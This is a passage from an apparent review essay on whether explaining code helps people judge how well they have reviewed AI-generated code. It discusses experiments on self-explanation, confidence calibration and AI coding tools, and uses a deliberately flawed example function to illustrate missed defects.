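| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Recommendation, reasons and detailed notes | 3.99 | 77% |

Every recommendation matched what the project had decided, so agreeing with the AI was always the "right" answer. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations help people notice when an AI is wrong. It gives some reason to doubt that trust follows accuracy, because participants trusted the AI most with the detailed notes but were right most often without them. However, the difference in how often they were right was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and a programming error paired changes with types of explanation unevenly.

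The detailed notes may have helped by giving people something to disagree with. All the participants who questioned the AI's reasoning in their written answers had seen the notes. One of them found the AI's argument plausible but thought the recommendation contradicted it, and decided against the recommendation. The AI was right in this case by the project's standard, but a reviewer would need to question its reasoning in the same way to catch a faulty recommendation.

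Von Zahn and colleagues have the best evidence that being given an explanation can help people judge their own performance. They asked 149 German estate agents to predict the asking prices of apartments, and 200 finance and insurance professionals to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. Participants could make each prediction themselves or hand it to an AI. Some first saw charts and examples of how the AI generally weighed the facts of a case. These participants' confidence matched their performance better, and they made better choices about which predictions to hand over.

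The improvement appeared mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from the participant's own. Von Zahn and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who learns that the AI puts a lot of weight on whether an applicant is a new client. If she has never thought this important, she may begin to doubt her judgment of new clients in particular. A comment that only repeats what code appears to do offers no such contrast. A useful explanation of `has_close_elements` would be "This ignores pairs of equal values." A reviewer who had never considered repeated values would learn about a gap in her own reasoning as well as a fact about the code.

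These results may not carry over to code review. The estate agents and finance professionals learned how an AI weighed a handful of facts, but a language model's explanation of its code may not accurately describe how it produced that code. The explanations also worked largely by making people less confident, which helps overconfident people but might do little for a reviewer like Ana, who already underestimates herself.

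### Trust in the tool and in oneself

O'Brien and colleagues surveyed researchers who program and found that confidence in evaluating AI output correlated with confidence in the tool (0.33) and confidence in doing the task alone (0.30). These last two kinds of confidence were almost unrelated to each other, so the correlations aren't just due to some people giving high ratings to everything. Together, the two account for about a fifth of the variation in confidence in evaluating AI output. The number of different checks people reported had a correlation of only 0.05 with that confidence.

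Respondents were also more confident about evaluating charts than other output, and one called a chart "literally visually validated". Errors in colours and labels are visible at once, but a chart can look right even when the code has silently dropped half the data. The survey did not measure accuracy, so we cannot tell from it how often that happens. More experienced programmers were somewhat more confident in their evaluations, although experience made no detectable difference to accuracy among Kaufman and Murali's participants.

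An AI tool's good record gives a reviewer reason to think that a change she approves is probably sound, but it is no evidence that she can find the faulty ones. Suppose an AI writes 100 changes and 10 of them are faulty. A reviewer who approves every change without reading it, and says each time that she is 90% sure it is sound, is perfectly calibrated but catches none of the defects. If a better model makes only 2 faulty changes in 100, she can honestly raise her confidence to 98%, and she will still catch none.

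This distinction matters for interpreting Fernandes and colleagues' experiments with law-school admission problems. In the first, 246 people used ChatGPT. In the second, 245 people used ChatGPT, 207 worked alone, and the researchers promised extra payment for accurate self-estimates. Everyone attempted the same 20 problems.

| Group | Actual score | Own estimate | Overestimate | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
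|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 82 | 77 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 86 | 83 |
| Second study, alone | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 78 | 73 |

In the second study, ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount, so people with ChatGPT overestimated their scores almost exactly as much as people without it. This comparison doesn't support Koch's presentation of the research as evidence that AI widens the gap between performance and self-assessment. People's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both groups, with an average AUC2 of 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without.

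Fernandes and colleagues base their finding that the Dunning–Kruger pattern disappeared with AI on a model in which a person's skill, θ, determines both the score and the self-estimate. Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion, the reverse of z:

```
actual share right    = Φ(θ)
estimated share right = Φ((θ + b) / σ)
```

Changing b raises or lowers everyone's estimates, and σ controls how closely the estimates bunch. When σ is 1, estimates spread out as widely as skill does. When σ is larger, weak and strong solvers give estimates that are too similar, as in the Dunning–Kruger pattern. In the first study, the best estimate of σ was 1.01 with ChatGPT, compared with 1.78 in Jansen and colleagues' data from people working alone. In the second study, it was 1.13 with ChatGPT and 1.53 without.

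Putting these values into the formula shows what a weaker and a stronger solver would typically claim.

| Group | Claim of someone who gets 50% right | Claim of someone who gets 75% right |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues' participants, alone | 55% | 69% |
| First study, with ChatGPT | 67% | 87% |
| Second study, alone | 69% | 82% |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 71% | 88% |

In the second study, weaker solvers overestimated themselves about as much with ChatGPT as without it, and the Dunning–Kruger pattern faded mainly because stronger solvers became more overconfident. It is also too strong to say that the pattern disappeared, because in the first study's raw scores the bottom group still overestimated itself by 4.5 problems, compared with 1.7 for the top group. More than half of the participants in that study scored 14, 15 or 16, so ChatGPT had removed much of the difference in performance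 that the pattern depends on.

These participants were estimating scores that depended heavily on ChatGPT. It averaged 13.7 on its own, and 59% of participants in the first study described relying on it with little question. Asked how many problems ChatGPT would have solved without them, participants guessed between 17 and 18 on average. They overrated ChatGPT by about as much as they overrated themselves, so much of the error in their self-estimates may have come from misjudging ChatGPT. Someone who knew its true average could have estimated their own score quite well without any insight into their own reasoning. A code reviewer's judgment is different, because even if she knows exactly how many defects a tool leaves, she still has to work out how many of them she finds.

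In both studies, participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores slightly more, with correlations of about 0.2. In an experiment by Li and colleagues that Koch describes, people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and the effect lasted after they stopped using the AI. A reviewer who uses an assistant that always sounds sure may therefore become more confident in her own reviews, even when she later works without it.

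Confidence in writing a function unaided may help a reviewer recognize a wrong version, but it doesn't mean the reviewer has worked out what this version does. Basili and Selby's code readers, who judged their own results best, had worked out what each part of the program did. Many of the people using ChatGPT did much less. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most rarely prompted it more than once per question, although the first study's logs average 2.4 prompts per problem, so some people must have prompted it much more often. Daniela da Silva Fernandes, who led the research, suggests that AI tools should ask users to explain their reasoning, but neither of her studies tested that.

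## How self-explanation changes confidence and accuracy

An AI tool that asked reviewers to explain a piece of code could either lower their confidence or raise it. Both can happen with this invented function, which should return the length of the longest run of equal values in a non-empty list:

```
def longest_run(values):
    best = current = 1
    for previous, value in zip(values, values[1:]):
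        if value == previous:
            current += 1
        else:
            best = max(best, current)
            current = 1
    return best
```

The loop compares each value with the one before it. `current` counts the run in progress, and `best` holds the longest run recorded so far. But the function updates `best` only when a value changes, so it never records a run that lasts until the end of the list. It correctly returns 2 for `[4, 4, 7]` but returns 1 for `[7, 4, 4]`, which should also give 2.

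### Getting stuck on an explanation

A reviewer who has only read `longest_run` will probably base her confidence on how easily it read, and it reads easily because the names are sensible and the loop has a familiar shape. To explain it, she has to say for herself what happens when two values match, when they differ and when the list ends. She may then find that she can't say where the last run gets counted. If she judges by that difficulty instead, her confidence will fall, and she may also find the defect.

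A reviewer may become less confident in her judgment of a function when she gets stuck explaining it. This makes her confidence more accurate only if she gets stuck more often on functions she has misjudged than on those she has judged correctly.

Psychologists have studied this kind of fall in confidence since 2002, when Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they can explain how something works in more depth than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question about how each one worked, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. The later ratings were lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms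 more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Code is a procedure too, but to find the defect in `longest_run` a reviewer has to know how its parts interact, which is more like understanding a zipper.

One reason for the illusion is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. The question "How does this work?" is also ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker, who asks the question to get instructions, not an explanation of radio waves.

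Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, tested how much of the illusion comes from this ambiguity. They had 83 students rate their understanding of 15 objects and then explain two of them, a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Some students rated their understanding in general, while others rated their understanding of the physical workings. Ratings fell much less in the second group, and for the pump the illusion disappeared. So part of the usual fall occurs because people first rate how well they know an object's purpose and later how well they know its mechanism. Reviewers might therefore judge their understanding more realistically, even without writing an explanation, if they were asked "Could you say what this function does at every step, including the last?" instead of "Do you understand this function?"

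Easy access to answers may add to the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. A code reviewer with an AI assistant at hand could make the same mistake, but she would probably notice it if she had to write an explanation of the code without the assistant.

Confidence can also fall for reasons unrelated to any particular gap in understanding. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023, *Broad effects of shallow understanding*) ran three online experiments in which people rated their understanding of six things, explained one, and then rated all six again. The second and third experiments also had a comparison group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table shows how far the average ratings fell on a seven-point scale.

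| What was rated | Fall in second experiment | Fall in third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The thing the person had explained | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| The five things the person had not explained | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| All six things, by people who explained nothing | 0.19 | 0.15 |

In the second experiment, people who had explained nothing lowered their ratings about half as much as those who had explained something. Rating their understanding a second time therefore seems to make people give a somewhat lower rating, even if they explain nothing in between. Explaining lowered ratings further, but ratings of things people hadn't explained fell at least as much as the rating of the thing they had. The third experiment mixed devices with natural events and economic questions, so some people became less sure they knew how snow forms after trying to explain a speedometer.

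These results suggest that people lower their ratings out of a general humility, and not only because they have found a specific gap. However, more people seem to have dropped out of the explanation groups than out of the comparison groups, which could have left unusually reflective explainers. Meyers and colleagues reply that the effects were smaller in the third experiment, where the groups were more uneven.

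General humility is much less useful to a reviewer than finding a specific gap in her understanding, because humility doesn't tell her which approvals to recheck. The experiments recorded people's ratings of their own understanding but didn't test that understanding, so the lower ratings may or may not have been more accurate.

Feeling less knowledgeable may not change a decision either. In 2013, Fernbach and colleagues reported that people took more moderate positions on political policies after trying to explain how the policies would work. Three close replications by Crawford and Ruscio, published in 2021, did not reproduce that effect. A code reviewer could likewise admit that she understands a function less well than she thought and still approve it.

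### Explaining why a verdict is right

Suppose a colleague asks the reviewer why `longest_run` is correct. To answer, she has to assume, at least for a moment, that it is correct and look for reasons. She might write, "Whenever a run ends because the value changes, the function compares it with the longest so far, and only then starts a new count." That is true, but it doesn't cover a run that continues to the end of the list. She may not notice the gap, because she was looking for reasons to accept the function and has found a good one.

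In a 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler concluded that people become more confident in a claim after explaining why it might be true, or even just imagining that it is. He argued that any task that makes people treat a claim as true can have this effect, because treating it as true changes how they see the problem, how they interpret the evidence and what they look for next. A reviewer who takes `longest_run` to be correct will read `return best` as "return the longest run", because that is what the line would do in a correct function.

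In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people two-choice questions and asked how likely their chosen answer was to be right. In one experiment, participants listed reasons for and against both answers before choosing, and their confidence then matched their accuracy much better. In another, participants chose first and then wrote a reason supporting their choice, a reason against it, or one of each. Only writing reasons against it improved the match.

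Writing a supporting reason didn't help, probably because people had already thought of reasons for their choice. This suggests that a reviewer who has already approved `longest_run` may gain little extra confidence from defending it. Asking her to defend it before she has made up her mind is riskier, since she may then reach her verdict while looking only for reasons to approve. But general-knowledge questions are a limited guide to code, because a reviewer can check a suspicion about `longest_run` by running it, while someone who thinks of a reason why one city might be larger than another may be unable to check it.

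Explaining can also draw attention away from exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, had people learn to sort items into categories. Explaining why an item belongs to its category encourages people to look for a broad pattern, which helps them learn if the pattern always holds. When there were exceptions, people who explained learned less well than people who didn't. Many defects are exceptions to a general rule. For example, `longest_run` handles every run correctly except the last, so a reviewer who has worked out the general rule may feel she has finished.

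Programmers often start from an account of what the code should do, even if no one asks them to defend it. In 31 of the 50 judgements from Kaufman and Murali's think-aloud interviews, the programmer read the English description or comment first and then looked at the code to confirm it. They started with the code in only 7 and went back and forth in most of the others. Reviewers need to know what the code is for, but reading the description first also gives them an expectation that they can easily mistake for something they found in the code.

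An explanation can sound convincing and still have a gap. The reviewer is more likely to notice the gap if she has to explain every step, and less likely if she can stay general or has to reach a conclusion chosen in advance.

### Learning more

Most experiments on self-explanation have measured how much people learn, not how well they judge themselves. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) reports results from a 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues. Across 69 comparisons, prompts to self-explain improved learning by 0.55 standard deviations (*g* = 0.55), which means that the average person who received the prompts did better than about 71% of those who didn't. In the nine comparisons from computer science, the improvement was 0.76 standard deviations.

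The effect depended on what people had to explain.

| What the prompt asked for | Effect on learning (*g*) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Working out a concept | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explaining | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justifying to someone else | 0.43 | 8 |
| Justifying | 0.42 | 20 |
| Reflecting on one's own thinking | 0.19 | 3 |

Prompts to justify something had a smaller effect on learning than prompts to explain it. That fits the concern about asking why code is correct, but the experiments also differed in subject, task and age group, so the wording of the prompts may not be the reason. Prompts to reflect on one's own thinking had an effect small enough to be due to chance. The experiments measured learning, so such prompts may still improve self-assessment. But the result gives a team little reason to expect reviewers to understand code better just because a form asks them, "How well do you understand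 this?"

People also seem to learn more from explaining something themselves than from reading an explanation. In the six comparisons where the other group received an explanation from a teacher or the learning materials, people who wrote their own learned more, with an effect of 0.35. The effect was about twice as large (0.67) when the other group received no explanation.

Some of the benefit may come from spending longer on the material. The effect was 0.72 when people who explained spent more time than the others and 0.41 when both groups spent the same time, though this difference could be due to chance. A fair study of explanation in code review would therefore have to give reviewers who don't explain the code the same extra time, which they might use to test it.

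If reviewers learn more about a function by explaining it, they should catch more of its defects, which would reduce overconfidence even if their estimates of how many they catch stayed the same. But most learning experiments gave people correct material and tested them on it. Students can learn a lot from explaining a sound method without getting better at noticing faulty ones.

### Knowing which texts one has understood

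Other experiments tested whether people can tell what they have understood. Participants read several texts, predicted how well they would do on a test of each one, and then took the tests. Researchers calculated a correlation for each participant, usually gamma, to see whether that person scored higher on the texts where they expected to. Code reviewers need much the same skill to know which of their approvals to recheck.

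In a 2020 meta-analysis by Prinz and colleagues, help made readers clearly better at telling which texts they understood, though still far from reliable. The analysis combined 28 results from 2,236 participants, and the average improvement was 0.46 standard deviations, as Janssen and Lazonder (2024) note in *Meta-analysis of Interventions for Monitoring Accuracy in Problem Solving*. The average correlation between how well readers thought they understood the texts and how well they did was 0.14 without help and 0.41 with it.

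But that average covers seven methods, including rereading, drawing concept maps and writing summaries some time after reading. Only two of the 28 results came from self-explaining. In an experiment by Griffin and colleagues, students who explained the texts to themselves judged their understanding more accurately. In one by Jaeger and Wiley, students who explained judged theirs slightly less accurately than students who didn't, though the difference could have been chance. Together, the two results show no reliable effect.

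The two experiments had similar participants, texts and procedures, so it isn't obvious why they disagreed. In Jaeger and Wiley's experiment, students who explained were, if anything, less likely to say they had based their predictions on how well they could connect and use the ideas. Prinz and colleagues suggest that reading and explaining at the same time was too much work. They point to two earlier experiments in which students explained the texts during a second reading and became better at judging their understanding. A reviewer may therefore do better to read a function once before explaining it.

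Fukaya found in 2013 that writing an explanation improved people's judgements of their own understanding, but that expecting to write one did not. If the same is true of code, asking reviewers to explain a change in writing will help them judge how well they understand it, but telling them that they might have to won't.

Wiley and colleagues (2016) also reported that students who explained what they read made more accurate judgements. But the researchers had also told these students that the tests would require inferences and shown them sample questions, and the comparison group got neither. Information about the tests could account for much of the improvement, because on its own it had the largest effect of the seven methods in the meta-analysis. Such information gives readers a better idea of what counts as understanding, so they stop judging themselves by how many details they remember.

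This resembles Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's finding that a clearer question made people's first ratings more realistic. A team could try the same with code by telling reviewers, "You will have to predict what this function returns for five unusual lists." A reviewer who expects that question has a reason to check whether she knows what happens at the end of a list.

Several of the other methods worked only when people produced something themselves. In one experiment, seventh-graders who drew their own concept maps became better at judging their understanding, while those who received finished maps did not. Timing also mattered, since summaries helped when students wrote them after reading all the texts but not right after each one. This is probably because students can repeat wording they have just read without understanding it, but after a delay they have to rely on what they understood.

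Reviewers can repeat wording even more easily because the code is still in front of them. For example, "If the values differ, it takes the maximum of `best` and `current`, then sets `current` to 1" only translates a few lines into English. Hiding the code would prevent this, but a reviewer explaining `longest_run` from memory might forget that the final update is missing, describe a correct version of the function, and become more confident in the code as a result. The students didn't face this risk because they were trying to understand accurate texts, not find mistakes.

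The correlations don't depend on the overall level of confidence, so they can't show whether the students were overconfident. Prinz and colleagues note that researchers have seldom tested how these methods affect overconfidence.

### Judging one's own solutions

Judging whether one's verdict on code is right is probably more like judging one's solution to a problem than predicting a test score. Janssen and Lazonder combined 35 studies of attempts to help people judge their own problem-solving in mathematics, science and reasoning. They measured accuracy as the gap, in either direction, between people's judgements and their actual performance. On average, the help improved accuracy by only 0.25 standard deviations, with large differences between types of help.

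| Type of help | Effect on accuracy (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies for thinking about how one solves problems | 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.70 | 3 |
| Work on the problem as a whole | 0.38 | 0.18 to 0.58 | 9 |
| An outside standard, such as the correct answer | 0.28 | 0.01 to 0.54 | 11 |
| Help with the steps of the solution | 0.27 | −0.07 to 0.60 | 3 |
| Training in judging one's own work | 0.15 | −0.06 to 0.36 | 4 |
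| A mixture of types | 0.08 | −0.08 to 0.24 | 3 |
| A change in when or how often people judge themselves | −0.40 | −0.52 to −0.29 | 2 |

Self-explanation belongs to the category of help with the steps of the solution, but that category's average effect of 0.27 overstates the benefit of self-explanation. Two of the three studies, both by Baars and colleagues, had secondary-school students explain the steps for solving biology problems, and neither found an effect. The third found that teaching university students a strategy for probability problems helped. Janssen and Lazonder also mention a study by Pilegard and Fiorella in which students wrote explanations but did not become more accurate about their own performance.

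These results are discouraging, but they aren't decisive for professional programmers. Secondary-school students benefited less from all kinds of help (an effect size of 0.12) than adults did (0.31). People also benefited more when they judged work they had just done (0.30) than when they predicted how they would do later (0.15), and a reviewer usually judges a verdict she has just reached. But effects were much larger in laboratories (0.65) than in classrooms (0.16), so a method that works in an experiment may do less in a busy team.

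Janssen and Lazonder suggest that explaining the steps may not be enough, because students also have to consider whether they understand the underlying ideas and chose a suitable method. In `longest_run`, each line does what it appears to do, so a reviewer can explain every line accurately. The defect is a missing step, and she has to compare the whole function with its purpose to notice it.

Outside standards have a modest effect on average, but they are more promising for code because running it provides one in seconds. If a reviewer predicts that the function returns 2 for 7, 4, 4 and then sees it return 1, she learns both what the function does with that input and that she had misunderstood it.

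Only two studies found that changing the timing of people's self-judgments did harm. In one, primary-school children judged their mathematics after a delay, and in the other, adults rated their confidence more often while working on puzzles. The adults seem to have relied more on their earlier expectations of themselves and less on how the work had gone. Repeatedly interrupting reviewers to ask how sure they are could therefore make their answers less accurate.

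### Three instructions for the same function

A reviewer asked to "explain how this works" may only state the function's purpose, such as "It finds the longest run of equal values." A better instruction would ask her to describe every step from the first value to the last, including what the function does with the final run. This gives her a good chance of getting stuck at the step she needs to check. But she may still write "and at the end it returns the longest run" without noticing that she has assumed this instead of checking it.

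"Explain why this is correct" is the riskiest of the three instructions because it presupposes that the code is correct, and a reviewer can satisfy it with true statements about the runs that the function handles properly. She might still find the defect if she tries to write something close to a proof, which has to cover the last run, but few people would take such a casual request that seriously.

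If she is asked to find an input that breaks the function, she has to look for a reason to doubt it, which is what helped in Koriat and colleagues' experiments. She might try a single value, for which the function correctly returns 1, and then 5, 5, 5, for which it returns 1 instead of 3. She can find this error without understanding the whole loop, as long as she knows the right answer and runs the code.

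A search that finds no faults is hard to interpret. A reviewer who tries 4, 4, 7 and then 1, 2, 3 and gets two correct answers may feel that she has tested the function thoroughly. How much more confident she should be depends on how often the same search would expose a fault when there is one.

To show the calculation with an invented example, suppose a reviewer checks 100 functions, half of them faulty, and follows each instruction for all of them. The table shows how often she gets a reassuring result.

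| Reassuring result | Sound functions | Faulty functions | Proportion sound after this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She explains how it works without getting stuck | 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 58% |
| She finds convincing reasons why it is correct | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 53% |
| She finds no input that breaks it | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 71% |

If she feels 80% sure after each of these results, she is overconfident by 22, 27 and 9 percentage points, respectively. She learns almost nothing from finding convincing reasons, because she can find them for most of the faulty functions too. She learns more from failing to find an input that breaks the function, but only because she is good at finding such inputs. If she could break only 5 of the 50 faulty functions, a failed search would leave a 53% chance that the function was sound, the same chance as after finding convincing reasons.

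In Kaufman and Murali's think-aloud sessions, ten programmers judged an assertion to be incorrect 29 times. In 18 of those cases, they worked through an example that would make it fail, without being prompted. In 14 of the 18, they already suspected the assertion was wrong and used the example to confirm it. One programmer said an assertion "doesn't look right" and only then tried an example. No one knows the corresponding proportions for code reviewers.

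Programmers who search mainly when they are already suspicious will rarely search where they most need to, because the defects that get through are in code that looked right. An instruction to find a breaking input could change that by making them search before they approve anything. One of the ten did this unprompted. He or she thought an assertion seemed right and then said, "let me think if I can break this." (It was in fact correct.)

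The sessions can't show how well the instruction would work. The programmers mostly searched where they had already noticed something odd, and counterexamples are probably easier to find there than in code that seems fine. An instruction that implies the code is broken may also lead to false alarms if a reviewer is wrong about what the output should be. Many problems, such as code that is hard to maintain or that correctly solves the wrong problem, don't show up as a wrong answer to a particular input.

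A reviewer can also use an explanation to decide which inputs to try. If she can't say where `longest_run` counts the last run, she can run it on a list that ends with its longest run. This lets her settle the doubt in a few seconds instead of just lowering her confidence.

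## Explanation prompts tested on AI-generated code

Reviewers can ignore an instruction to explain the code, or satisfy it with a sentence that explains nothing. A programming tool can make this harder by withholding AI-written code until the user explains it. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) built such a tool and tested whether novices who used it were better at repairing their programs later.

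### The Explanation Gate

The 78 participants were students or recent graduates of coding bootcamps. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the web toolkit used in the task. They had up to 90 minutes to build an application in which students log in, browse a catalogue, enrol in courses and get a warning if two courses clash. One group of 26 wrote it by hand. Another group used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and the last used the same model behind what Sankaranarayanan calls an Explanation Gate.

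Whenever the AI inserted at least two lines or 50 characters at once, the gate blocked the change and opened a window with an instruction to explain the code's "causal logic" and the question "How does it handle state updates?" An application's state is the data it currently holds, such as the list of courses a student has chosen. A second model, GPT-4o, scored the answer from 1 to 5, and the user needed at least a 3 to continue.

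An answer that only restated the code scored 1, and one that picked out a relevant part without connecting it to anything else scored 2. To get a 3, the user had to explain how the parts worked together, for example that the program waits for the database to confirm an enrolment before it updates the list, so that the two stay consistent. Answers that also considered what might go wrong scored 4 or 5. After a low score, GPT-4o asked two or three guiding questions without revealing the answer, and the user tried again.

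Participants met the gate 6.6 times on average and needed an average of 2.4 attempts to pass each time. Of the rejected answers, 62% only repeated the AI's prompt or the names in the code. These answers explained nothing and made up about 150 of the novices' 412 attempts, or more than a third. A review form that required an explanation would have accepted them all if nobody read them. The tool logged the scores but not the text of the explanations, so GPT-4o's scoring is hard to check.

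Once the applications were built, Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI and put a fault into each participant's program. In simplified form, the original code for enrolling in a course was:

```
const reply = await fetch('/enroll');
if (reply.ok) showCourse(); else undo();
```

The word `await` makes the program wait for the server's reply, and the next line shows the course only if the enrolment worked. Sankaranarayanan removed `await` and the code that undoes a failed enrolment. On a slow connection, a course would appear and then vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the cause.

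| Group | Score of the application | Minutes spent building it | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 65.2% | 88.4 | 18 of 26 (69.2%) |
| Unrestricted AI | 92.4% | 48.2 | 6 of 26 (23.1%) |
| AI with the gate | 89.1% | 64.6 | 16 of 26 (61.5%) |

The two AI groups built applications of similar quality, but the success rate for repairs was 38 percentage points higher with the gate. Each group had only 26 people, so the 95% confidence interval for that difference is wide, from about 14 to 63 points. The gate probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

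### Why the gate may have worked

Explaining the code is only one possible reason for the difference. The gate's question about state updates pointed participants to the mechanism that Sankaranarayanan later broke. Of the gate-group participants who fixed the fault, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. The same question might have been much less useful if the fault had been in the code that detects clashing courses.

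The gate also gave people feedback and slowed them down. They spent a median of 14.2 minutes on its questions, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay itself may have contributed. Some evidence suggests that explaining can help without extra time. In *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?*, Chen gave 92 people an hour to practise calculus. Those who wrote explanations and got an AI's feedback on them later scored 11.9 points higher on questions that required new reasoning than those who only practised. But this group, too, both explained and got feedback, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

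Explanations from the AI may have helped too. The six people with unrestricted AI who repaired the fault had asked it to explain something 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for the twenty who failed. Those who succeeded may have learned from the answers, or they may have been more capable and curious programmers to begin with.

Repairing this fault was also easier than reviewing code in one important way, because participants knew that something was wrong and could see the symptom. A reviewer has to decide whether anything is wrong, and can raise a false alarm. The gate was meant to make people understand code before using it, so participants did not have to say whether the code was sound.

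Sankaranarayanan did not ask participants how well they understood their programs or whether they expected to be able to fix them. One participant said the window "made me realize I didn't actually know why the state was updating", a discovery that should lower a reviewer's confidence. But passing the gate could easily raise it again. The ten people in the gate group who failed to repair the fault had all written explanations that GPT-4o accepted. If they took this as proof that they understood the code, they were probably too confident.

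### Confidence after working through the code

In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked about confidence. They first tested seven ways to make students engage with AI-written code. Students typed over the code, reassembled its scrambled lines, fixed errors that an AI had added, turned an outline into code, answered questions about the code, worked out each step before seeing it, or predicted the values of variables as the program ran. A comparison group received only the code and the AI's explanation.

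In the version closest to self-explanation, an AI highlighted three to five parts of the code and asked a short question about each. It scored the answers and gave feedback, and students had up to three tries. One student complained of understanding only small pieces of the code, not how it worked overall. This is a serious weakness when the task is to find a defect like the missing step in `longest_run`.

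Afterwards, the 82 students wrote similar programs without AI. Those who had worked out each step in advance averaged 58.3 out of 100, compared with 31.5 for the comparison group. But each group had only 10 or 11 students, and none of the seven techniques was reliably better than receiving the code and its explanation.

The techniques also affected how often students ran the code after receiving it. The comparison group ran it 3.9 times on average, while students who had predicted the values of variables ran it 0.6 times. This was reasonable, since they had already watched it run. A reviewer who has just written an explanation may also feel she has checked the code, but she won't have seen it run. If she then tests less, she could miss more defects even though she understands the code better.

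Kazemitabaar and colleagues measured self-assessment in a second experiment, in which 42 students each used three techniques on different topics. In Lead-and-Reveal, students described in their own words what the next step should do, got feedback from an AI, and then saw the line of code. In Trace-and-Predict, they saw the code, predicted the values of variables, and then explained the code's purpose. The third technique again showed them the code with the AI's explanation. After each technique, students rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could write, modify or extend similar code without AI. Later they filled in missing lines in two programs on each topic.

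| Technique | Average score | Correlation between confidence and score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's explanation only | 57.6 | 0.16 | 8 minutes |
| Lead-and-Reveal | 55.0 | 0.26 | 14 minutes |
| Trace-and-Predict | 64.3 | 0.15 | 21 minutes |

Kazemitabaar and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that Lead-and-Reveal brought students' perceived ability closer to their actual ability. They drew it because only Lead-and-Reveal had a statistically significant correlation between the two, but they didn't test whether its correlation of 0.26 was reliably higher than 0.16 or 0.15. With 42 students, chance could easily produce a difference of about 0.1. The improvement would also be small. If we picked two students at random, the more confident one would have the higher score about 58% of the time with a correlation of 0.26 and 55% with 0.16.

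Even the statistical significance of the 0.26 correlation is doubtful. The reported *p*-value of 0.017 matches 84 independent pairs of ratings and scores, but there were only 42 students. The analysis seems to have counted each student's two programs separately, although each student gave one confidence rating for both. With 42 independent pairs, the *p*-value would be about 0.10.

The experiment doesn't measure the gap between perceived and actual ability, because the students' ratings from 1 to 5 can't be compared directly with their scores. The correlations also combine three topics, so they may partly reflect students noticing which topics were hard without knowing much about their own skill. The same may be true of the professionals in Basili and Selby's study.

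If Lead-and-Reveal did help, one reason could be that students often got its questions wrong. They scored 58%, compared with 76% on the questions in Trace-and-Predict, so they had more evidence of what they couldn't do. But Lead-and-Reveal is the technique least like reviewing, because students had to explain what the code should do before they saw it. When they explained code they could already see, as a reviewer would, the correlation was no higher than when they only read the AI's explanation.

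### Confidence before and after training

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting*, report a much larger change. They taught 22 students who had recently taken a first programming course to write prompts that make an AI act as a tutor instead of giving the answer. The correlation between students' confidence in using AI for learning and their scores on a prompt-writing test rose from −0.15 before the training to 0.54 afterwards. Average confidence rose from 3.72 to 4.63 out of 5, and average test scores rose from about 37% to 80% of the available marks.

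Xiao and colleagues say that the training corrected students' perceptions of their ability. But all the students took the training, so it is unclear whether taking only the two tests would have had the same effect.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the change may be that the students learned the marking scheme. The graders looked for six things in each prompt, including the role the AI should play and the student's own level. Before the training, no student specified a role, and almost none mentioned their level. They didn't know what the graders were looking for, so they could hardly have predicted their own scores. During the training, they practised all six parts and got feedback on each. That may have helped them judge their prompts, much as readers judge their understanding better when they know what the test will cover. A code reviewer rarely has a marking scheme for the defects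 in a particular code change.

The numbers are also uncertain. With 22 students, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.54 runs from about 0.15 to 0.78. The reported *p*-value fits a sample of about 16 better than one of 22, but the *p*-value for the earlier correlation fits 22, so the two correlations may not cover the same students. Most students must also have given the top rating afterwards, since the average was 4.63, so a few less confident students could have strongly influenced the result.

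The students weren't explaining code or looking for defects in it, so their results are better evidence that people can learn to judge a skill once someone has shown them what counts as doing it well.

### Writing down what the code must do

In the experiment that comes closest to measuring overconfidence, people described the code before it was written. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, had 72 people who had taken courses in software requirements write a Python function with ChatGPT's help. One task was to suggest free times for a meeting, and the other to check whether a set of requests could be met with limited resources.

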